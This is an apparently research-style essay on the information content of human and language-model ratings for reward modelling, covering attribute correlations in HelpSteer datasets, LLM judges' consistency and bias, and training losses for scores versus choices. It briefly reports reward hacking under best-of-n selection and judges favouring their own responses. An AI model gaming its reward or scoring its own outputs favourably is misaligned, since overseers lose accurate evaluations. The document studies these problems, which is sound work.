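A rater's overall score predicted the panel's view of an essay's logic better than the rater's logic score did. This may be partly because the overall scale was finer, running from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10.

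The panel's overall scores also correlated with its scores for these three attributes at 0.976 to 0.993. Averaging over 12 raters removes most of the individual raters' errors, so the attributes must either really be correlated or appear to be for a reason the raters share. Bannò and colleagues say both real overlap and halo may be involved.

More direct estimates of halo depend so much on the analysis that figures from different studies aren't comparable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated how far one rater's attribute scores correlate beyond what a many-facet Rasch model predicts. For the trained human raters of two sets of school essays, these residual correlations were 0.36 to 0.59 when the model also included AI judges, but 0.00 to 0.26 when it included only the human raters.

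Scoring attributes separately seems to reduce halo, at least for AI judges. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score each of five writing skills in a separate request, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. If we treat these values as e, and assume r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, five scores give 0.96 bits about overall quality, up from 0.81. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo. A project could do the same with people by giving each attribute to a different rater, but every extra rater would have to read the response.

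### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the five attributes that HelpSteer2 reused. Its dataset has 37,120 responses, each scored by one person. The table shows how closely the other four attributes follow helpfulness. The bits measure information about the helpfulness score in the same dataset, which is not the same as quality that raters agree on.

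| Attribute | HelpSteer: correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer2: correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 (0.94 bits) | 0.943 (1.59 bits) |
| Coherence | 0.635 (0.37 bits) | 0.498 (0.21 bits) |
| Complexity | 0.236 (0.04 bits) | 0.181 (0.02 bits) |
| Verbosity | 0.256 (0.05 bits) | 0.060 (0.003 bits) |

These figures can't be summed, because the attributes carry overlapping information. In the first dataset, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and all four attributes together explain 73.0%. Coherence on its own gives 0.37 bits about helpfulness, but once correctness is known, coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.01 bits.

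The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is higher in the second dataset, HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that when nearly all responses are coherent, accuracy matters more to how helpful they are. Averaging could also have raised the correlation. HelpSteer2's training labels are averages of the three scores that agree most, and averaging raises the correlation between two attributes whenever their true scores correlate more strongly than their errors.

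If 0.943 is the correlation between such three-person averages, it is too high for independent errors. A single score has a reliability of about 0.79 on both attributes, so the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92. Correcting the correlation for unreliability in both averages gives

0.943 / √(0.92 × 0.92) = 1.03

True scores can't correlate above 1, so the errors must correlate too. Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, the errors in the averages would have to correlate at about 0.3. If the errors were identical, the true scores would still correlate at 0.94. If 0.943 were the correlation between single scores instead of averages, the corrected value would be 1.19, which is even less compatible with independent errors.

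Halo could cause these shared errors, but so could a generous rater, who raises both scores, or a rater who misses a factual mistake and so overrates both correctness and helpfulness. Filtering may have made the ratings look more reliable than they are. If so, the errors would have to correlate even more strongly.

On these figures, an average of three helpfulness scores gives roughly 1.8 bits about the helpfulness that raters agree on. The average correctness score adds between 0 and 0.3 bits, depending on how much of the overlap between the two scores comes from shared errors. Two more helpfulness ratings with independent errors would add about 0.35 bits.

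Unlike correctness scores, verbosity scores carry almost no information about helpfulness, so most of their information about a response's length and detail is missing from the helpfulness score. Given helpfulness, verbosity therefore adds more to the profile than correctness does, but it adds almost nothing to a prediction of overall quality.

### Training on one attribute or five

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone, both starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They compared the two on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher.

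| RewardBench category | Five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

The four extra attributes did not help overall. The 0.6-point gap between two single models is too small to show that the extra attributes did harm, and the five-attribute model was ahead on Chat-Hard, where a model must choose between a good response and an excellent one.

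This result fits the calculations above. RewardBench tests only which response is better, and the rating guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". The other attributes can therefore help only by correcting errors in the helpfulness scores. Correctness is the attribute closest to helpfulness, and its scores seem to share many of those errors.

Attribute scores look more useful when they are added to choices between responses. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model with two outputs, one trained on choices and the other on attribute scores. With a small base model, 40,000 choices and the HelpSteer2 scores, the output trained on choices reached 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for a model trained on the choices alone.

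The joint model was also less prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. To test this, the researchers generated up to 405 responses to a prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and scored it with a larger reward model. As the number of responses grew, the joint model's picks kept improving, while the ordinary model's picks got worse in some of the tests.

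But these experiments don't isolate the value of having several attributes. The joint model was trained on human scores that the ordinary model wasn't, so adding helpfulness scores alone might have worked as well. Poor attribute predictions can also make the picks worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained the two models separately and averaged their outputs, the picks in one test were worse than those of the choice-trained model alone.

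Training a model on several attributes together doesn't seem to make it much worse at each one. *MENLO* (2025) covers how native-like responses sound in 47 languages. A single model trained on all the paper's quality dimensions did about as well as separate models for each, except on local factual knowledge.

### Reasons to collect attributes anyway

An attribute unrelated to quality can still improve an estimate of quality if it reveals an error in another score. In the earlier example, where all the raters favoured long responses, fifteen raters gave only 1 bit about quality, and hiring more would have added little. If the project also measures how long each response is for its prompt, it can subtract the effect of length and get 1.85 bits from the same fifteen raters. This assumes that length is unrelated to quality and that the project can estimate the effect of length accurately.

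HelpSteer2 includes a practical version of this correction. Wang and colleagues combined the five outputs of their 70-billion-parameter reward model with these weights:

overall score = 0.65 helpfulness + 0.8 correctness + 0.45 coherence + 0.55 complexity − 0.4 verbosity

If two responses have otherwise equal scores, the wordier one gets the lower total. The researchers chose the weights by searching for the best results on RewardBench, so those results may overstate how well the weights work elsewhere.

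Separate scores also let a project change such weights without collecting new ratings. When the team used the same reward model to pick the best and worst responses for further training, it counted only helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A tutoring service might prefer simple language and a legal service more detail, but neither could make that adjustment from a single combined score. For the same reason, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tells an AI judge to treat complexity and verbosity as descriptions of a response, not as qualities to maximise.

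Attribute scores can also control a model's style directly. For the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that match requested attribute scores. Requesting higher verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, while requesting higher complexity increased the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

They also retrained this model leaving out one attribute at a time. Its score on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.54 to between 6.92 and 7.17. Even removing verbosity lowered the score by 0.47 points, although verbosity adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness. This kind of training uses the whole profile to distinguish kinds of response, so information that is useless for ranking can still matter. However, removing correctness alone lowered the score to 6.92, almost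 as far as removing all five attributes did (6.90), so the separate drops don't measure each attribute's independent contribution.

Profiles also matter when one serious failure should rule out a response. The profiles 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 and 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 have the same average, but a project team may want to reject only the first. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. The criteria correlated at 0.60 on average, and the paper estimates that they measure two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still affected which attempts passed, and three did so mainly by blocking attempts near the threshold.

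A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, and it can have dozens of entries. Each yes/no criterion raises the maximum information by 1 bit, but the rubric still delivers less than the maximum. In *Autorubric*, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 criterion checks. By the earlier conversion for repeated choices, each verdict carries about 0.46 bits about the judgement they share. A whole rubric carries less than that per criterion if the criteria overlap and the errors are independent.

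Using attribute scores for diagnosis requires reliable differences between them, which are harder to obtain than a reliable total. Bannò and colleagues tested whether single human raters could identify the attributes on which an essay was unusually weak or strong compared with its own average. On a measure from 0 to 100 that heavily penalises false alarms, flagging every attribute would score 12. Single raters averaged 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths, and two raters together did better.

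Written explanations can also show what is wrong with a response. In HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 response pairs, each pair has an overall preference score, and up to three raters briefly explain their choice. An explanation can mention a problem that no attribute covers, but it is harder to average than a score.

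## Ratings given by language models

Language models now supply many of the scores that developers use to train and evaluate other models. The developer gives a model a response to score, the scoring criteria and a scale, and asks for a number. Researchers often call a model used this way an LLM judge. Like a person's score, a model's score can carry information about the judge's own stable opinion or about a quality that people agree on. For models, the amounts of these two kinds of information can differ greatly.

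### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When it is about to write a score, it might give 3 a probability of 0.3 and 4 a probability of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, the software prints the most probable token, 4. At a temperature of 1, it picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it prints 4 in 70% of runs and 3 in the rest.

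If a language model judge gives a response a 3 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.7, the probability-weighted average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses this kind of average as the judge's score. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that the average can distinguish responses that have the same most probable score. If another response gets a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, its most probable score is also 4, but its average is 4.3.

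Most of the companies whose models were tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) don't reveal token probabilities. Users can still estimate the average score by running the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1. In the example above, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the mean of 20 scores has a standard error of 0.10. The randomness helps here just as slight inconsistency among human raters can make up for a short scale.

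Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two kinds of score. The judges had to score the better of two responses higher, and a tie counted as half right. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the results on RewardBench when the judges scored each response separately and gave no explanation:

| Judge | Scale points | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, average | Ties, most probable score |
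|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 72.0% | 79.3% | 24% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. On the pairs that GPT-4o tied on the nine-point scale, the average was higher for the better response 72% of the time. That adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. Lengthening the scale to 99 points did not improve either kind of score.

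Asking for a brief explanation before the score made the probabilities more concentrated. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and the accuracy of Llama's average fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Once a model has written an explanation, the explanation largely determines the score, but another run might have produced a different explanation and a different score. Capturing that variation requires several complete runs. These judges date from 2024, but Liu, James and colleagues also found in *JudgeMoE* (2026) that scores based on the probabilities usually beat the printed number.

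### Whether a model repeats its own scores

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models score 58 responses from 1 to 10, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. The ICC for a single score was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. One score therefore gives 0.62 bits about the judge's own long-run average for the response with GPT-4o-mini, and 1.07 bits with GPT-4.1-mini. The mean of ten runs would give 1.93 and 2.57 bits, respectively.

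Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, and the scores averaged above 9, which lowers the ICC. The noise between runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. If a more varied set had true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points and the same noise, one score would give 1.80 bits.

The same models also chose between the two responses to each question, and 13.6% of their choices differed from their usual choice for that pair. At a temperature of 0, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small variations in how the provider's computers process a request. However, the main experiment also randomized the order of the two responses. If the runs at a temperature of 0 did too, some of the changes may come from a preference for the response shown first or second.

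Repeating a fixed prompt misses another source of variation, the wording of the prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a project usually settles on one wording of its instructions, so every score depends on that wording. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the judge's usual choice changed in 5 of 20 cases. A retest with only the original wording would have counted the effect of the wording as part of the judge's stable opinion.

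Making a judge more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their sources, and ran each model three times. They then turned sampling off, so that each model would always give the same summary the same label.

| Judge | Agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
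|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off sampling should raise a judge's agreement with itself to nearly 1, but accuracy without sampling was slightly lower than in an ordinary single run. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points because it removed some of the noise, whereas turning off sampling only makes the judge repeat one answer.

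### Repeatable scores with little information about quality

A language model judge can repeat its scores exactly and still provide little information about what people value, as it would if it scored responses only by their length. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, small models each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine people's ratings, which converts to 0.06 and 0.09 bits. Disagreement among the people can't explain these low correlations, because the nine agreed almost perfectly. The responses came from a very weak model, and LLaMA-3-8B scored them 23 points too high on average.

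Norman and colleagues found the same problem when they tested 21 models on choices between two responses. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, but it chose the first response at a rate 19 percentage points from an even split, even though it saw every pair in both orders. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it was right 64.5% of the time, which gives 0.06 bits per choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but was right 96% of the time, which gives roughly 0.7 bits per choice.

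The 21 models differed much less on MT Bench when the standard was human preference. They matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of cases, excluding ties. According to a figure Yagubyan cites, people agree with one another on 81% of MT Bench comparisons, so inconsistent human labels probably hide some of the differences between judges.

A judge can also have a lasting preference for its own writing. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) had nine models score their own and one another's responses to 596 prompts, and collected human scores for the same responses. It estimated how much higher each judge scored its own responses than other models' responses with the same human score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

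The human raters' average alpha was only 0.28, so noise in their scores could produce part of this pattern. If a strong model's responses are better than their human scores indicate, a judge that scores them accurately will seem biased towards them. Similarly, a weak model that scores its own responses accurately will seem biased against them. But noise doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, also favoured its own responses.

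### People and models on three numerical ranges

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by people and models on the same items and scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. The students used the scales in random order, in sessions about a week or more apart.

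All raters could give fractions on every scale, so the 0-5 scale didn't force coarser rounding. For example, a rater could express 7 out of 10 as 3.5 out of 5. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the numerical range, whereas the questionnaire experiments varied the number of points.

| Scale | Reliability of the 12-person average | Estimated reliability of one person | Bits from one person's score about the opinion people share | Reliability of the six-model average | Agreement between the two averages | Bits from the models' average about the people's average |
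|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.94 |
| 0-10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.75 |
| 0-100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.88 |

The human reliabilities of 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 are for ratings averaged over twelve people, and would be extraordinary for single raters. The separate results for men and women confirm that these are averages. If 0.957 is the reliability for twelve people, the averaging formula predicts 0.917 for six. On the 0-5 scale, reliability was 0.904 for the six men and 0.933 for the six women.

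The 0-10 scale had the lowest human reliability and the lowest agreement between people and models. Most of the drop in human reliability came from the men, whose reliability fell to 0.836 on that scale, while the women's was 0.932, almost the same as on 0-5. With so few people, one or two unusual raters could cause the men's drop. The best scale for agreement between people and models also varied by task, with 0-100 best for sentence similarity and 0-10 best for MT Bench. Liu, James and colleagues also found that the best range depended on the judge and the dataset. Li and colleagues' overall preference for 0-5 is therefore weak evidence for using that range on a new task.

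The type of task affected reliability much more than the scale did. On the 0-5 scale, the reliability of the six-model average was above 0.95 for three benchmarks, but only 0.632 for MT Bench and 0.573 for SummEval. The reliability of the human averages on those two was 0.899 and 0.930. The next table converts the 0-5 results to bits.

| Task | One person's score, about the opinion people share | One model's score, about the opinion models share | Six-model average, about the people's average |
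|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Open-ended answers (MT Bench) | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

On the first three tasks, the models' average was more informative about human opinion than one person's score. It was less informative than one person's score for open-ended answers and summaries, which most resemble the responses that reward models score. Each row is based on only 25 items, so the exact values are uncertain. The conversion may also understate how much information the models' ratings carry, especially for summaries, because these coefficients count differences in severity as error. Li and colleagues report that the two averages correlated fairly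 well on SummEval despite the low coefficient, so adjusting for severity could recover some of the bits.

Pooling all 150 items hides this variation, which is why the six-model average has a reliability of 0.944 in the first table. The choice of model also matters. Across all items on the 0-5 scale, GPT-4o's scores alone gave 0.79 bits about the people's average, while Mistral-7B's gave 0.32.

Changing the scale also changed some models' judgements. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured how well the scores agreed across scales. The ICC averaged about 0.95 across models for toxicity, but 0.74 for MT Bench, where Mistral-7B's was 0.48. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 1.

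### Errors that several models share

Averaging several models' scores removes only the errors that they don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average. For k judges whose errors correlate at c, the equivalent number of independent judges is

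k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguous sentences with slim human majorities could explain only some of this overlap. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for choices between responses, where ten models were worth 3.5 independent judges.

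These studies used categories and choices, but the same reasoning applies to graded scores. Suppose half the variance in each model's scores comes from quality and half from error, and any two models' errors correlate at 0.391. The average of nine models then gives 0.83 bits of information about quality, compared with 1.66 if the errors were independent. An unlimited number of models would give 0.92. As with human raters, agreement among the models can't reveal their shared errors, but comparing their scores with human scores for some of the same responses can.

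## Reward models trained on scores compared with reward models trained on choices

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model's outputs fit the human labels. If part of a label doesn't affect the loss, the model can't learn from that part, however reliable the raters were.

### What the basic losses use and discard

For scores, the usual loss is the squared error:

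loss = (reward − score)²

If similar responses received 2, 3 and 4 equally often, this loss is smallest when the model gives them all a 3. For choices, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = −log σ(gap)

The gap is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The model assigns probability σ(gap) = 1/(1 + e^−gap) to the rater's choice, and the logarithm is natural. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a gap of −1, where the rejected response has the higher reward, gives a loss of 1.31.

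A reward model trained with squared error preserves the level of the scores it was trained on. If those are helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, its outputs mostly fall in that range, so a project can discard every response below 2. The Bradley-Terry loss, used to train on choices, depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so it doesn't fix their level. On RewardBench, the best choice-trained model from Wang and colleagues gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

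Scores also contain the rater's severity, which squared error can't distinguish from quality. A choice cancels severity because one person judges both responses. Subtracting one rater's two scores cancels it too. Take the earlier example in which quality accounts for 40% of the variance, severity for 10%, taste for 20% and occasion for 30%:

| Label for a pair of responses | Bits about the difference in shared quality |
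|---|---|
| Difference between scores from two raters | 0.37 |
| Difference between two scores from one rater | 0.42 |
| Which response that one rater prefers | 0.24 |

One rater's two scores also give 0.33 bits about the pair's average quality, while the choice gives none. The figure in the last row holds if people choose by comparing two separate impressions. They may choose more accurately when they read the responses side by side, because small differences are easier to notice.

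Squared-error training normally fits each score separately instead of fitting the difference between two scores, so differences in how harshly raters score remain in the labels as noise. But a model that predicts scores well also predicts choices well. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error of the rewards is 0.5, and the errors for the two responses are unrelated, the predicted probability of a choice is off by at most 0.25 on average. A model that predicts choices well can still predict scores badly, because it can get the difference between two scores right while getting both scores wrong.

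### Using the strength of a preference

A plain choice leaves out how much better the chosen response is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marked neither response as valid. The six graded options can carry up to 2.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a plain choice.

Two variants of the Bradley-Terry loss use this strength, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

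margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, pushes the gap to exceed m. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, counts a "much better" pair three times.

| Model's gap | Rater's strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, right direction | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1, right direction | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
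| 1, wrong direction | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| 3, wrong direction | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss penalises a correct prediction with too small a reward gap as heavily as a small mistake. The scaled loss penalises large mistakes most heavily.

The strength of raters' preferences can also change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, 60% of raters call A slightly better and 40% call B much better. The plain loss is smallest when A's reward is 0.41 higher. The scaled loss gives B's supporters three times the weight and is smallest when B's reward is 0.69 higher. Regression would probably give B the higher reward too, because B's average score would be higher.

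Raters agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of their preferences. The weighted kappa of the raw preferences was 0.489, which converts to 0.48 bits about the preference that raters share, compared with 0.45 bits from one helpfulness score at the first stage of collection. Kappa rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues filtered the preferences as they had filtered the helpfulness scores, and to 0.878 after they also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. These values convert to 1.34 and 1.52 bits, but both steps select for agreement, so 0.48 bits is the safer estimate for one rater's answer.

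### The matched comparison

Datasets of scores and datasets of choices usually contain different prompts and responses, so comparing models trained on them doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of label. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same raters scored both responses to a prompt and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind and tested them on RewardBench.

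| Loss | Started from the base model | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. The results fit that conclusion but can't establish it. With 2,985 tasks and an accuracy near 93%, the standard error is about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between regression and scaled choices could easily be chance. The 1.5-point gap between regression and plain choices is more likely to be real. Each figure comes from a single model, picked for its RewardBench score from several learning rates and saved checkpoints, so all of them partly reflect luck.

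The training setups also weren't exactly matched. After the exclusions, 7,118 pairs had usable preferences, about two-thirds of the pairs with scores. The regression models made two passes over their data, while the choice-trained models made one because further passes made them overfit.

Training on scores and then on choices gave the best result, 93.7, perhaps because the choices contained information that the scores lacked. Another test supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness scores into choices, which therefore held no information beyond the scores, and used them for the second stage. The four category scores then averaged 92.9, no better than the regression model alone.

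The extra information was probably modest. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that choices capture finer distinctions. But some of that consistency could be chance. If three raters see no difference and each picks a "slightly better" option at random, they all pick the same response a quarter of the time. With five raters, at least three always pick the same response, and the procedure kept the three most similar answers, so the preference would always look consistent. If a fifth of the pairs had five raters, as the average number of raters suggests, random choices would produce a "consistent" preference in 40% of pairs. Raters also had instructions to prefer the shorter response when everything else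 was equal, which would create consistent preferences that reflect only length.

### A comparison across 40 smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with 40 base models of up to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model once on the HelpSteer2 scores and once on the plain choices from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Regression on the scores did better than training on choices for 37 of the 40 models. The average RewardBench result was 75.6 with regression and 62.6 with choices, on a scale where guessing would get 50.

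The 13-point gap is far larger than the one Wang and colleagues found, and much of it seems to come from problems in training. Ahrabian and colleagues report that the choice-trained models overfitted and were unstable. Their choice-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.7. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from the same model, trained it on preferences from the same dataset with the margin loss, and reached 80.2. The margin alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since it did not improve on plain choices when Wang and colleagues started from the base model.

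The regression models also had an advantage because they learned all five attributes, and Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights for combining them by testing on held-out preferences. They suggest that the gap narrows for stronger base models, but their results are mixed. The gap was 15.8 points for gemma-2-9b, the best base model for regression. The experiment does show that regression is easier to get working on a small dataset.

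### Choices with more than two levels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, developed a theory of graded choices. They turn each label into a number z from 0 to 1, where 1 means that A is better, 0 means that B is better and 0.5 is a tie. The loss then becomes

loss = −z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap)

where the gap is now A's reward minus B's. The theory rests on a single assumption, that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. Suppose this share is 0.8. Two-level labels must then be 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. Three-level labels could be 1 for 60% and 0.5 for 40%, which also averages 0.8 but has a variance of only 0.06. With five evenly spaced levels, the variance could be as low as 0.01.

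The expected loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the average label. Finer labels help because they vary less around that average. Liu and colleagues prove that the model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a type of model can fit pure noise, is never higher with finer labels than with two-level labels.

They tested this with simulated labels. A large reward model supplied the "true" probability that people would prefer each response, and the researchers generated labels with different numbers of levels from it. These are the average RewardBench accuracies over five runs:

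| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie. The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, but human labels may not. A rater who finds A slightly better is reporting a personal opinion, not estimating that 75% of people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest writing such percentages into the guidelines, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, but raters might not be good at estimating these percentages.

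Afsharrad and colleagues train the reward model together with cut points on the gap between the two rewards, so they don't have to assign numbers to the labels by hand. These cut points work much like the ones that divide a rater's impression into scores. The probability that a label is at level k or below is σ(cut point k − gap). They compared this method with the older losses using three base models and human preferences from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and dataset. RM-Bench is another test of whether a reward model prefers the better response.

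| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cut points (symmetric) | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Fixed probabilities for each label | 73.8 | 59.9 |

Learned cut points had the best average on both benchmarks but came first in only seven of the 12 comparisons. Among the older losses, scaled beat margin in five of six comparisons on RewardBench, but margin beat scaled in four of six on RM-Bench, so Wang and colleagues' preference for the scaled loss may not carry over to other tests. Fixed probabilities, trained with the loss that Liu and colleagues used, did worst on average, possibly because the chosen numbers didn't match what raters meant by the labels.

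Afsharrad and colleagues also report that learned cut points reduced the average reward gap in wrongly ranked pairs by 87% compared with plain Bradley-Terry. That figure is hard to interpret because the gaps from the two models aren't on the same scale. Their method penalises large cut points, which tends to keep all the rewards small.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic model of rewards. Using the plain Bradley-Terry loss therefore assumes a particular pattern of randomness in people's choices.

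### Usable information

Mutual information measures everything an ideal reader could extract from a label or a text. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Usable information, also called V-information, measures only what a given class of models can extract. To estimate it, researchers train one model with a piece of information and another without it, then test both on predicting new labels. The usable information in bits is how much lower the average −log2(probability assigned to the actual label) is for the model trained with the information.

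In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare how well three kinds of description of a rater predict that rater's answers: demographic details, examples of the rater's earlier answers, and "value profiles", which are short descriptions of the rater's values that a language model wrote from those examples. A model with 9 billion parameters predicted the answers of raters who were not in its training data.

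The examples contained the most usable information. Value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it on all four large datasets. Demographics helped little except on a survey of political opinions. Profiles written by two smaller models gave no significant benefit on a toxic-language dataset, so the amount of usable information also depends on which model writes the profile. All these results concern how a particular person will answer, not how good a response is.

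The same method can measure how much a reward model has learned from choices. A model with no information about two responses can only assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per choice. If the reward model's average log loss on new pairs is 0.85 bits, it has extracted 0.15 bits per choice. Rater inconsistency limits how much a model can extract. If each choice matches the rater's stable preference 80% of the time, as the three-day retest implied, the limit is 0.28 bits per choice on average.

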